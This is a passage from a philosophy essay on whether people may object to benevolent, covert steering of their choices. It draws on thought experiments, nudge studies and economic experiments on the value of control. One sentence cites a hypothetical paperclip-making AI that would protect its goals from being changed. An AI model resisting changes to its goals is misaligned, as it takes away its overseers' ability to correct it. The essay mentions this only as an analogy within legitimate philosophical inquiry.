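In one of these surveys, from 2011, Weijers told students that Boris would still make autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 75 out of 124 thought he should connect. In 2012 he told a new group that it would only *feel* to Boris as if he made autonomous decisions, and a little over half still thought he should connect. Whether the decisions were real seems to have made very little difference. This is some evidence against the view that most people would give up a lot to make their own choices. But the machine also offered Boris a vastly more enjoyable life,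 and the students were advising a stranger. They may have thought that real choices matter for their own sake but that this much enjoyment matters more.

Preferring the status quo may not always be a bias. According to *Experience machine experiments*, Smith suggested that people may stay in the machine to keep their existing relationships, which could be sensible. A man who refuses to leave because his wife doesn't exist outside the machine has a reason beyond habit. Others reply that we should trust philosophers' judgements about such cases over students', which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection. That would help only if training in philosophy makes people less attached to the life they know. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks that psychological factors explain much of people's reluctance, and now includes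 risk aversion among them. He also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

So Nozick's case supports Tom less than it once seemed to. But status quo bias doesn't explain Tom's reaction well, because he has been a teacher for ten years and the steered life is now his status quo. The bias might explain why he doesn't want to leave teaching, but not why he wishes Ruth had left him alone. If anything, it should have made him more forgiving of her.

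### Steered well since birth

Someone who has never been steered much might refuse a benevolent steerer out of habit. Bostrom and Ord (2006) designed a test for this in *The Reversal Test*. People who think it would be bad to increase something are asked whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present amount is best. If they can't, they may have status quo bias.

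Tom passes the simplest version of the test. He doesn't want more people secretly arranging his life, and he would be glad if the ones already doing it, such as advertisers, stopped.

The test is harder to apply to someone like Nora, whose wise and loving aunt has steered her since birth. The aunt chooses Nora's friends, raises subjects at the right moment and quietly makes sure that things turn out well. Nora knows about all of it and is happy. When the aunt offers to stop, Nora asks her to continue. Tom, who has no such aunt, is offered one and declines. Each seems simply to prefer what they are used to.

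Bostrom and Ord accept that the harm done in making a change can be a good reason not to make it. Nora has never made an important decision without help and would probably make some terrible ones. Tom has built his friendships and self-respect around deciding things for himself. To test for bias, we have to imagine these harms away, perhaps by giving Nora a lifetime's practice overnight.

If Nora still wants her aunt, Tom may say that her answer doesn't count, because the aunt shaped it. The dean's success with Beth supports his objection, but Tom's father also shaped Tom's answer by steering him so badly. A fairer judge would be more like Boris, someone who had spent alternate years with and without the aunt, had been equally happy in both, and then learned which years were which. She may well prefer the years that were her own doing, or she may not care.

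A further version of the test covers cases where circumstances change first. Suppose a flood of clever advertising pushes Tom into bad decisions, and Ruth secretly pushes back just hard enough to keep his decisions as good as they used to be. Many people would tolerate that. Then the advertising stops. If Ruth carries on, Tom will decide better than he did originally, and it would be strange to object to the improvement after accepting the steering that produces it. Bostrom and Ord would take this as a sign that he should have welcomed her help from the start. But Tom could say that he accepted Ruth's steering only as a defence against worse steering, as people accept a bodyguard while someone is threatening them. His reason would be that he wants as few people as possible secretly influencing his decisions, which doesn't depend on how good those decisions originally were.

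### The nudge or its aim?

Experiments on nudges give the critic some of his best evidence. In *On the Misplaced Politics of Behavioural Policy Interventions* (2017), David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers asked Americans what they thought of nudging as a tool of government, and varied the examples they gave. People were more comfortable with nudges when the example served a policy they supported or came from a president they liked. This was true of liberals, conservatives and professional policymakers. When the researchers described nudges without mentioning a particular aim or politician, the political divide disappeared.

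So at least some people who say they object to nudging object to the nudge's goal, which suggests that many people would change their opinion of nudging if given a different example. But these people were judging government policy, where it's reasonable to worry about who will use a tool and for what. A woman who distrusts one president more than another can still dislike being nudged by either. The results give her reason to check whether she would mind just as much if she approved of the goal. Tom has already passed that check, since he minds having been steered even though he is delighted to be a teacher.

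Other studies keep the aim fixed and vary the method. Gidon Felsen, Noah Castelo and Peter Reiner (2013) compared overt nudges, which people can notice and think about, with covert ones, which work without their awareness. Their American respondents tended to prefer the overt kind. Since both kinds had the same aim, this looks much more like a stable objection to covert influence than a reaction to the aim. The objection seems fairly mild, because many people accepted covert nudges too.

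*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (George Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a default still influences people who know about it. Participants filled in hypothetical instructions for their medical care at the end of life. One option was already selected as the default, either to prolong life or to favour comfort. The researchers told some participants about this before they chose, and others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still influenced people's choices, and telling them about it made little difference.

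If everyone had a strong and easily triggered dislike of being steered, many of these participants should have rebelled. They didn't, which counts against the idea that the preference is a simple reflex. People may not mind a nudge when somebody is open about it, or the participants may have had no firm view and found the default as good an answer as any. But going along with a default isn't the same as approving of it, and their situation was unlike Tom's because nobody had kept the default secret from them for ten years.

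### A preference about nothing?

The last debunking argument concerns what Tom thinks he is objecting to. Steven Byrnes, whose essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* describes our idea of the will as a first cause, also explains where he thinks this idea comes from. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People's behaviour surprises us, and we treat this unpredictability as something inside them, not as a gap in our knowledge.
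2. We do the same with ourselves. We imagine a self that wants things, and we don't imagine anything further back that causes it to want them.
3. Nothing in the world matches this picture, so our objection to manipulation, which relies on it, rests on a confusion.
4. It seems better to want sensible things than "confused nonsense things".

The picture has odd consequences. Byrnes notes that he could regard the hormone that makes him want lunch as partly a puppeteer. And someone who could predict a person very well might not think about letting her decide, just as a man balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether he is letting the rocks be themselves.

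Byrnes poses the last step as a question and doesn't recommend manipulation. He jokes that humans are luckily too bad at philosophy to go insane, says his answer is more or less that "it all adds up to normality", and leaves the details for another time. He also points out that a false picture can be harmless. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night because his visual sense of its distance is wrong. He could still work at NASA and calculate paths to it.

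The third step is also open to doubt. Byrnes says that the picture is partly a product of Western culture and that experienced meditators can lose it entirely, though he thinks they end up with something just as muddled. But if these people still object when somebody lies to them or exploits their moods, the objection doesn't depend on the picture.

### Rebuilding the idea

John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of intelligent agents, replied to Byrnes that there may be a precise idea of non-manipulation after all. He supposes that an intelligent mind solves a large problem by dividing it among its parts. One part might do better on its own problem by taking over another part and making it help. If the parts kept doing this, the mind could never finish anything complicated. So any mind built this way must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses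 that different minds would arrive at much the same one.

Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. For example, someone drying a sweater for a party keeps the party in the back of her mind, so she doesn't shrink the sweater. Wentworth replied that people often get caught up in small tasks and forget what they were for. He admits that his argument doesn't identify the precise idea. Even if he is right, it may not help Tom much. Parts of a mind have to leave each other alone so that the whole can work, but a well-run mind might benefit from letting one wise part steer the others. Tom and Ruth aren't parts of anything, and Tom wants to know whether he can object when her steering works.

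Compatibilists answer more directly that free will never required an uncaused self, and several commenters on Byrnes's essay say something similar about manipulation. One describes it without mentioning the will, as a case where a person who wants something tells someone falsehoods, and the listener acts on them in a way that serves the speaker. Another says he acts most freely when what he did is explained mainly by his own psychology, and not by his surroundings or someone else's schemes. This is close to Enoch's account of what nudges damage, and neither he nor Enoch denies that people's wants have causes.

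A further commenter borrows an idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, known as the reflection principle. Normally, if you somehow learned that you would be 80% sure of rain tomorrow morning, you should be 80% sure of it now, because your later self will know more. In symbols, where *r* is any degree of confidence,

P<sub>now</sub>(rain | P<sub>later</sub>(rain) = *r*) = *r*.

The principle fails if you expect that by then you will be drunk, or will have forgotten something, or that someone will have deliberately confused you. The commenter calls a change of mind legitimate if the principle holds for it, and this test doesn't require an uncaused self. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in themselves as legitimate.

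This works well for Ruth's second round of dinners. If Tom had known beforehand how she would choose the guests, he wouldn't have treated his future forgiveness as a discovery. His view of the first round is less clear, since he did learn a lot about teaching. The commenter admits that we still need to know what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values.

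Byrnes accepts that a muddled idea can be close to a well-defined one, but he thinks arguing over which one the word really means is pointless. He mentions Daniel Dennett, who defended a compatibilist view of free will in a 1984 book and wrote in a 2015 preface that perhaps he should have dropped the term. But Tom's objections don't depend on what the word means. He objects that Ruth used his moods, kept the lawyers away and might have carried on until he gave in. Each of these claims can be true or false even if everything has a cause. If he was also upset because he had imagined himself as the uncaused author of his career, he should give up that part of his complaint.

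### When the concept fails

This leaves the question of what people should do when a value rests on a mistaken idea. Byrnes refers readers to a 2012 post by Wei Dai, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which considers agents whose goals refer to things in their model of the world. If an agent gets a better model that lacks those things, its goal may stop making sense. Dai's example is a robot that collects loose change. A prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on modern particle physics. The new model contains no coins, and the robot crashes.

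Dai suggests that people are in a similar position. We divide the world into ourselves, other people and things, and we think of pain as a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such categories or labels. People keep the everyday picture and consult the scientific one when they need to. Dai thinks this is clever but might not work in a future where minds can be copied or merged. He also questions our confidence that our values can be translated at all, since there may be no principled way to do it, or several.

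Once Tom gives up the idea of an uncaused self, his dislike of manipulation could translate into several separate wishes: that nobody deceive him, that his life depend on what he decides, and that nobody else have picked the result. His old idea of the self supported all three, so each now needs its own reason. He may find that he cares a great deal about not being deceived but can't think why he ever cared whether somebody else had picked the result. Another person might keep different wishes without making any mistake.

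If Tom should give up his whole preference against being steered just because steering isn't a concept in physics, he should also stop caring whether he enjoys his job. Happiness, a good career and Tom himself belong to the same everyday picture of the world as steering does.

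## Does the objection remain when the steering is benevolent and correct?

Tom has good reasons to be wary of most people who might steer him, but those reasons may not apply to Ruth. We can find out whether he has any other objection to her steering him by taking away the practical reasons against being steered, one at a time, and asking whether he still minds.

### Taking the reasons away

The obvious worry is that a steerer may be selfish or mistaken. So suppose Ruth wanted nothing for herself and judged careers so well that she would have been right about almost any of her friends, not just Tom.

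Tom might also get worse at making decisions. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that our powers of judgement, like our muscles, improve only with use. Someone whose friends had steered him into every job, flat and marriage would struggle to make such decisions without them. But we can suppose that Ruth steered Tom only once, and that he made enough other decisions that year to stay in practice.

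A less familiar reason to object is that anything with aims judges a change to those aims by the ones it has now. Suppose a woman has spent years campaigning against factory farming, and someone offers her a pill that would make her stop caring about animals. She would be perfectly content afterwards, but she refuses because she cares about animals now and thinks the world would be worse with one campaigner fewer. She needn't value independence at all. The paperclip-making AI in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* would protect its goal for the same reason. Both would happily accept a change that made them better at what they were already trying to do.

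This reason is hard to remove, because it makes it unclear what counts as "correct" steering. In the version of the story where Tom arrived at university wanting money and status, and the dinners replaced those aims with a love of teaching, Ruth harmed him by the values he had then. She did him a favour by the values he has now, but he got those values from her dinners. She could appeal to an independent standard by which teaching is the better life, though Tom, as he was then, might reasonably have asked why he should care about that standard. The cleanest solution is to suppose that Tom had always wanted to see children learn, and that Ruth only got him into the career that served this aim.

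That leaves the case where a selfless, reliable friend steered Tom only once, towards something he already wanted. If he still wishes she hadn't, he seems to value not being steered for its own sake.

### Can anyone imagine it?

Tom has never met anyone as reliable as this Ruth, so even if he accepts the description, he may still be reacting to the ordinary meddlers he knows. R. M. Hare argued in *Moral Thinking* (1981) that our intuitions suit the cases we usually meet, so we shouldn't trust them much in fantastic ones. The experience machine surveys give this some support, since people's answers shifted when Weijers removed things that the story was never supposed to include.

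Tom can partly get round the problem by imagining cases he finds believable and working out where they lead. Suppose he rates how much he would mind being steered, from 0 to 10, by friends who are wrong 40% of the time, then 20%, then 10%. If he answers 8, 4 and 2, his objection shrinks in proportion to the risk, and we can expect it to vanish when the risk does. If he answers 8, 5 and 3.5, his ratings fit the line

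objection = 2 + 15 × (chance of error),

and 2 points remain when the chance of error is zero. He never has to picture an infallible friend. The line might bend near zero, though, since people often treat a tiny risk very differently from no risk at all.

As Shelly Kagan pointed out in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), arguments of this kind also assume that each factor makes the same difference whatever else is present, which isn't always true. Trusting a friend may be valuable only where she could let you down, and if we stipulate that she can't, there is nothing left to trust her about. So if Tom finds that he doesn't mind being steered by the perfect Ruth, it doesn't strictly follow that he only ever minded the risk.

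### What might be left

If Tom still has an objection, he should be able to say what it is, and one possibility is that he wants to be the author of his own life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. A politician may agree that his ghost-written memoirs are accurate and better than anything he could have produced, and still wish he had written them. Tom may feel the same way about the year he became a teacher. But Raz says *part* author, and other people had shaped Tom's life long before he met Ruth. He has to explain why her influence undermines his authorship when the influence of his father's love of trains doesn't.

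Another candidate is achievement. Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about its result. Tom's lessons are his own achievement, because Ruth was never in the classroom. Finding the right career was also difficult, and he didn't quite do that himself. How much this matters depends on whether he thinks of choosing a career as something to be good at. Being told the last answer in a crossword takes away something that being told the right platform for a train doesn't. Achievement also can't explain why Tom minds the stranger's dinners more than the burst pipe, since he would get no more credit with the pipe than with the dinners.

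Equal standing explains the pipe case better. Seana Shiffrin argued in a 2000 article that paternalism typically involves replacing someone's judgement with your own, on a matter that is properly theirs, because you think yours is better. A pipe has no judgement to substitute for Tom's. Ruth did think she knew better than Tom, and we have stipulated that she was right, but that doesn't make the decision hers. If a colleague of Tom's marked more accurately than he does, she would still have no right to let herself into his classroom at night and re-mark his pupils' essays.

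### The kind master

Philip Pettit has given the best-known argument that power over someone can be objectionable even when its holder is kind. He belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is free when nobody dominates them. On this view, you dominate someone if you can interfere in their choices as you please and they have no control over whether you do. A slave whose gentle master never gives an order is therefore still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

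In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit takes an example from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife and lets her do almost anything she likes. He forbids her macaroons, which she can hide in her skirts. Nineteenth-century law and custom would let him forbid much more, and she gets her way only because he is in love with her. Pettit thinks this dependence on his love makes her unfree.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit defends this with an argument that starts from Isaiah Berlin. Berlin held that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to like his cell. To be free, a person needs even the doors he doesn't want to go through to be open. Pettit adds that the prisoner can't free himself by charming the jailer into leaving the door unlocked either. If changing the jailer's wishes can't make the prisoner free any more than changing his own can, his freedom can't depend on what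 the jailer happens to want. The prisoner depends just as much on the wishes of a naturally kind jailer, who leaves the door open without being charmed.

This strongly supports Tom's objection, because Ruth's benevolence is a fact about what Ruth wants, and making her kinder doesn't change that. Even if Tom had been heading for teaching all along and she had cancelled the dinners, he could still complain that she had the power to change his mind.

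In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny claims that this argument proves too much. If the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, then any four of Tom's neighbours dominate him, since they could band together and overpower him. A state could protect him only by having more power than they do. The citizens could keep the state in check, but then they could band together against him too, so nobody could escape domination. If we answer that such interference is too unlikely to count, then interference by a kind enough master is also too unlikely to count.

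Pettit can reply that four neighbours who haven't agreed on anything aren't yet an agent, so there is no will for Tom to depend on. That helps, though they could easily reach an agreement.

Kolodny thinks the slave of a kind master still has a complaint, but about inequality rather than a lack of freedom. The complaint is that the master stands above him, with more power and authority over him and nothing to balance it. Neighbours who might gang up on Tom don't give him this complaint, because they aren't his superiors.

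Tom can test whether he minds the inequality or the false friendship by imagining that, throughout the year of the dinners, he had also been secretly steering Ruth, just as skilfully, away from a man he thought wrong for her. Neither would then have been above the other. Some people in Tom's position would laugh and consider themselves even, and they probably minded the inequality. Others would think the friendship had been even more false than they had realised, because both friends had been deceiving each other. Kolodny's account fits this second reaction less well. It also fits Tom's father, who really was in charge of him, better than it fits Ruth.

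Pettit's argument relies on the fact that Ruth could have wanted something else. If she were so good that she could only want what is best for Tom, he would no longer depend on her whim, and it would be less clear that she dominates him.

### Nothing left at all

Sarah Conly thinks people greatly overrate making their own choices. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she defends coercive paternalism, which means forcing people to do what is good for them. She doesn't dispute their goals. A smoker wants to live to see his grandchildren, but he smokes because he is bad at imagining his own old age and assumes he will be lucky. Conly thinks the state should sometimes take the option away, because psychologists have found so many errors of this kind and people are so bad at correcting them. She would ban cigarettes, for example. She supports such a law only if the activity goes against the person's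 own long-term aims, the law works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no other measure would achieve the same result more efficiently.

The usual complaint is that steering people for their own good is disrespectful. Conly answers that respecting people means treating them as they are, and people are not very good at choosing for themselves. A law that makes short-sighted drivers wear glasses doesn't insult them. A ban also doesn't put anyone above anyone else, since the people who draft it have the same weaknesses and have to obey it too.

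This is a good reply to the worry about equal standing, at least for public laws. It helps Ruth less, because she exempted herself. Conly's view gives Ruth little support anyway. Conly dislikes nudges, partly because they are manipulative and partly because many people ignore them and keep making the mistake. She prefers an open ban. She counts any resentment of the ban as a drawback, but expects it to fade, as resentment of seat belt laws did.

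Welfarists think that nothing matters except how well people's lives go, so whether they must agree that Tom lost nothing depends on what makes a life go well. If it is pleasure, Tom's only loss was the unpleasant evening caused by Ruth's confession. If it is getting what you want, and Tom wanted to find his own way, then his life went a little worse in that respect for ten years, whether he knew it or not. A welfarist who holds the second view can't dismiss Tom's preference without knowing whether Tom would keep it on reflection.

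The hardest challenge from this side is to ask Tom what was worse about his life. He may not have an answer, but perhaps he doesn't need one. Arthur Ripstein imagines a man who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves everything exactly as he found it. You are no worse off, but most people still think he has wronged you, because it is your bed. Tom can say that Ruth wronged him in the same way, without making his life worse. A welfarist will reply that we only object to the napper because a society that tolerated such people would soon have worse intruders. That may be how the rule arose, but most people who hear the story don't seem to be thinking about later intruders.

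### What people will pay for control

Economists have tried to measure in money how much people value control itself. They take the amount a person gives up to make a decision herself and subtract the value of everything else she gets by making it. If they have accounted for all of those other benefits, the remainder is what control is worth to her.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz asked one participant, the principal, whether to run a project herself or delegate it to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, one of which usually pays the principal more and the other the agent. That person also picks an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and pays for the effort. The principal makes her choice by naming the lowest effort she would accept from the agent, and she keeps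 control if the agent has chosen less.

Her minimum is the point at which she doesn't mind which of them runs the project. Keeping control gives her one gamble, and handing it over to an agent who puts in exactly her minimum gives her another. Later she sees both gambles mixed in with others, with no mention of the project, and states the smallest sure payment she would take instead of each. If she cares only about the payments, the two amounts should be the same.

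Suppose she earns 180 points if her own version succeeds, 140 if the agent's succeeds, and 100 if either fails, and that an effort of *e* deducts 0.01*e*² points. She plans an effort of 40 if she keeps the decision, which deducts 16 points, but she will hand it over only if the agent puts in at least 60.

| | If it succeeds | If it fails | Chance of success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps control | 164 | 84 | 40% | 116 |
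| She hands over | 140 | 100 | 60% | 124 |

If she is neutral about risk, she will ask for 116 points in place of one gamble and 124 in place of the other. The price of control, as a share of what she gets by keeping it, is

(124 − 116) / 116 ≈ 6.9%.

An agent's effort of 40 would already have given her 116 on average, so she had no financial reason to insist on 60. The formula accounts for any dislike of risk because it uses the amounts she states herself, and for generosity or envy because the gambles include payments to a second person.

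Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of principals put a positive price on control. The price was higher when more money was at stake. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) point out in *Decision Rights* that it was also higher when the principal's interests were closer to the agent's. That is a little surprising if people keep control only because they fear someone else will use it selfishly.

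The result has held up. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with the original instructions and software and found no significant differences from the original results. They mention that Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, also found a positive value. Buffat and colleagues then had pairs of people make the principal's decisions together. Pairs who got on well often placed no significant value on control. Pairs who didn't get on valued it about five times as much as pairs who did, and about twice as much as individuals did. Buffat and colleagues didn't assign pairs to get on or not, so we can't be sure that friction caused the difference, but the value people place on control seems to depend partly on their circumstances.

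### Choosing, or being left alone

A person might pay for control because she likes choosing, because she likes having power over others, or because she doesn't want others deciding what happens to her. Only the last is close to Tom's preference. Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate the three motives.

They say that a person has freedom when her own preferences determine what she gets, power when they determine what someone else gets, and faces interference when someone else's preferences determine what she gets. They measure each by how much you can learn about the result from the relevant person's preferences. If a player is equally likely to prefer either of two cards and always takes the one she prefers, learning her preference raises the probability of that card from ½ to 1, so her freedom is log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. If the other player instead chooses her card without regard to what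 she wants, you learn nothing about the result from her preference, and her freedom is 0 bits.

In their experiment, 244 students in Cologne played in pairs. One player in each pair bid for the right to pick a card. If she won, she could take the card that paid her more. If she lost, the other player picked the card that paid him more, without knowing which paid her more, so she had an even chance of the higher or the lower payment. When these were 75 and 25 points, she could get 75 by winning and would get 50 on average by losing, so someone neutral about risk should have bid 25.

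Bidders offered more than would be expected from their answers to a separate questionnaire about risk. On average, the excess was about 20% of the difference between the two payments, or about 10 points in that round. In some rounds, the winner's choice didn't affect the other player's payment, so winning gave her no power over him. People still bid about as much. In another version, the winner's box held only one card, which gave her the higher payment. She was safe from the other player but had nothing to choose, and the excess was about the same. Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people were paying to avoid interference. This motive best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of bidders, depending on the version and the assumptions, while ordinary attitudes to risk explained most of the rest.

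The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. People who simply overbid in auctions would also overbid by the same amount in every version. The analysis of the single-card version, which matters most to the argument, covers only 22 bidders. The other player also wasn't steering anyone. He took the card he liked, and the bidder had to accept his choice.

People will give up money for control even when nobody could interfere with them. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one, and asked them separately how likely each answer was to be right. By those estimates, people who only wanted money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of her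 expected earnings to keep control. Some of what looks like a desire for control is overconfidence. A 2012 draft of the paper compares participants with people whose estimates are accurate, and by that comparison only 34% of the extra bets on themselves have no explanation except a desire for control. The partner didn't know when he answered whether the participant had bet on him, so participants had little reason to fear that he would use his answer to steer them, and they seem to have wanted to rely on themselves.

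In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) came closest to the case of a steerer who can't get it wrong. They first asked each person to choose between pairs of lotteries, adjusting one lottery until she found the two equally good. Then they offered her two such lotteries and asked what she would pay to pick one herself rather than have someone else pick for her. Because the two were equally good to her, choosing for herself had no practical benefit.

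Across 1,422 people, the average price for being able to choose was 5% of the lottery's expected value, but responses varied widely. About 54% would pay to choose, offering 14% on average. Another 19% wouldn't pay anything, and the remaining 27% would pay *not* to choose, offering 9%. These estimates are less reliable because some people answered inconsistently and may not have found the two lotteries equally good. But among the half who answered very consistently, the average price was slightly higher, at 5.6%.

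In a further version, a coin toss replaced the other person. The average amount people would pay fell by half, though nearly 47% would still pay something. This is a small-scale version of Tom's choice between the stranger and the burst pipe. People apparently pay partly to keep the decision from another person and partly to make it themselves, whoever or whatever would otherwise make it.

Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, sampled the general population in nine countries and found that the preference was widespread but differed starkly between countries. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019), in *Don’t Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*, asked whether people reject interference only to affect the outcome, and report that 20% of their subjects rejected interference. Neither study found a desire for control that everyone shares.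 The people who pay to hand over a choice are also evidence against the view that everyone, deep down, wants the final say.

### A price is not an endorsement

Economists call these prices "intrinsic" because nothing in the experiment explains them, which isn't quite what philosophers mean by final value. Freundt and colleagues could remove the practical benefits of choosing from their lotteries, but not the habits their participants arrived with. Someone who has learned from bad experiences to keep decisions in her own hands may do so in a laboratory, where it does her no good. She would pay the same price as someone who values choosing for its own sake. Paying participants doesn't remove this difficulty, which Tom also had in imagining a perfect Ruth.

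The stakes were also low, and the decisions were about lotteries, cards and quiz questions. Neri and Rommeswinkel's participants earned about €11 on average from the card game. Such choices may not predict what people want when more is at stake. A person might pay a few cents to pick her own lottery but let a friend choose her pension. She might also pay nothing to pick the lottery but refuse to let anyone interfere in her marriage. None of the experiments included a friend who had worked out what was best for the participant and quietly arranged it.

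Above all, nobody asked the participants whether they approved of giving up money for control. Their choices don't show that they did, since a smoker may pay for cigarettes every day and still wish he didn't want them. Bartling and colleagues showed their principals the gambles that followed from their choices and let them change their minds, which is more reflection than most experiments allow. But they didn't tell the principals that they were giving up money for control, or ask whether they wanted to be people who did that.

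An experimenter could show the principal in the example the table and tell her that she had lost 8 points by staying in charge. She might say she had misunderstood the game, or be embarrassed and ask for less next time. If she thought it over, understood exactly what she was giving up points for, and asked for 60 again, her answer would be much better evidence than the original 6.9%.

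## What steering would a reflective person accept?

The people who paid to keep a decision in their own hands presumably also get advice from friends and reminders to floss from their dentists. Nobody could live an ordinary life while objecting to every deliberate attempt to influence them. A reflective person who keeps the preference therefore has to work out which kinds of steering it covers.

### Steering on request

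In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release, and then he blocks their ears with wax. When he begs, they do as he told them. They override what he wants at the time, but it would be odd to say they wrong him, because he knew what the song would do to him and will agree with his earlier self again once the ship is out of earshot.

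In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates and expects to grow more conservative with age. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests it might seem to her that she made the promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it. This case is harder than that of Ulysses and the Sirens because the husband has changed his mind without being enchanted, and he may have good arguments.

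*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes a case that makes self-binding look more doubtful still. A devout Christian Scientist's religion forbids him a blood transfusion, but when he is close to death he gives in and asks for one. Enoch thinks the doctors clearly should give it to him. Now suppose the man had told them a year earlier to ignore any such request. He would be in much the same position as Ulysses, yet most people would be far less willing to ignore his later request than Ulysses's. Perhaps we side with the earlier Ulysses partly because he is the one who wants to live.

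Coaches and therapists do something similar with less at stake. A runner pays a coach to shout at her when she wants to stop, and she may not mind if he falsely tells her she is on the last lap. A man who is terrified of flying asks a therapist to make him less afraid. He already knows the accident statistics, so he doesn't expect her to do it by argument alone. The runner and the man have each agreed to an aim and roughly to a method, and they can leave at any time. But if the coach pressures the runner to quit her job so that she can train more, the fact that she hired him to push her doesn't justify it. The therapist's case is more delicate, because therapy often changes what people want from it. If she comes to think that the man's real trouble is his marriage, she can say so and ask whether he wants to discuss it.

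### Steering children

Parents have to start raising children before the children are old enough to agree to how they are raised. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper about how AI systems shape what people want, point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Aristotle thought moral education should train desires through habit, and public health programmes treat the wish to smoke as something to change. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions is that people endorse the influence on their values when they reflect on it. A three-year-old can't yet do much reflecting, so this condition has to refer to the adult she will become, and her upbringing will also shape what that adult endorses.

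Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off choices the child could make for herself as an adult. No upbringing keeps every choice open, since a girl who practises the violin for three hours a day probably won't become a gymnast. But Feinberg's idea still distinguishes Tom's father, who meant to keep deciding for him, from parents who make their son share his toys and later let him argue with them about it.

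### Sarah Buss on love

*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* observes that good friends and spouses are always steering each other's moods, cheering each other up and calming each other down. It adds that this sometimes seems wrong. A widow, for example, may not want to be cheered up at the funeral. Cohen counts a good deal of ordinary tact as manipulation, such as soothing an insecure guest so that the evening goes well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he therefore denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Tillman, in *Ethical Seduction*, writes that people sometimes want to be wooed and swept off their feet.

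In *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), Sarah Buss argues that when it is wrong to manipulate or deceive someone, the reason has relatively little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two parts to her argument. First, manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. Second, an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because it is everywhere and often does good. Her main example is romantic love, which may be impossible without some manipulation. If she is right, Tom can't object to manipulation simply by saying that he wants to run his own life.

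Martin and Strudler (2012) answer the first part in *Much Ado About Truth* with an example Buss also uses, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes deceives Cordelia about his love and his plans until she falls in love with him, then leaves her. As Martin and Strudler reconstruct Buss's view, a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in her circumstances. Cordelia did that, so on this view Johannes didn't undermine her autonomy. Taylor similarly denies in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that false beliefs make a patient's decision less autonomous.

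Martin and Strudler imagine that scientists have secretly put your brain in a vat, where you seem to choose pancakes every morning. The choice makes sense to you, but there are no pancakes and you have no mouth. They conclude that a deep enough factual error makes a choice less autonomous, unless the error is your own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. Columbus was wrong about reaching India, but he sailed autonomously because he knew he might be wrong and took a reasonable gamble. Neither exception applies to Cordelia, who wasn't at fault and didn't know what she was taking part in. Martin and Strudler also argue that by relying on Johannes to tell her the truth, she let him make part of her decision, and that he compromised her autonomy when he betrayed her trust.

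The argument about trust is the better of the two. If only error mattered, an innocent mix-up of letters would have reduced Cordelia's autonomy just as much, and we still wouldn't know what was wrong with deceiving her. But neither argument fits Ruth's case very well, because she didn't lie. Enoch's account of nudging is more useful here. On that account, autonomy requires both that a person has a choice and that her own say explains why her life fits her commitments. Buss can reject this idea of autonomy, but then she and Tom mean different things by the word.

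The second part of Buss's argument is stronger. A reflective woman may well want a partner who plans a "chance" meeting and saves his compliments for the right moment. But it matters to her who does this and how. Martin and Strudler think that seduction is done rightly only if the person seduced is complicit. A woman who notices that the same man keeps sitting next to her, and moves her coat to make room, has joined in. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* opens with a scene from Neil Strauss's book about pick-up artists, in which a man shows off his technique on a waitress. She isn't interested in him and hasn't joined in, but he gets her to remember feelings of attraction and then attaches them to gestures and objects. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues that some seduction is always at least presumptively wrong, even when the seducer uses no force or fraud and doesn't exploit anyone's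 desperation.

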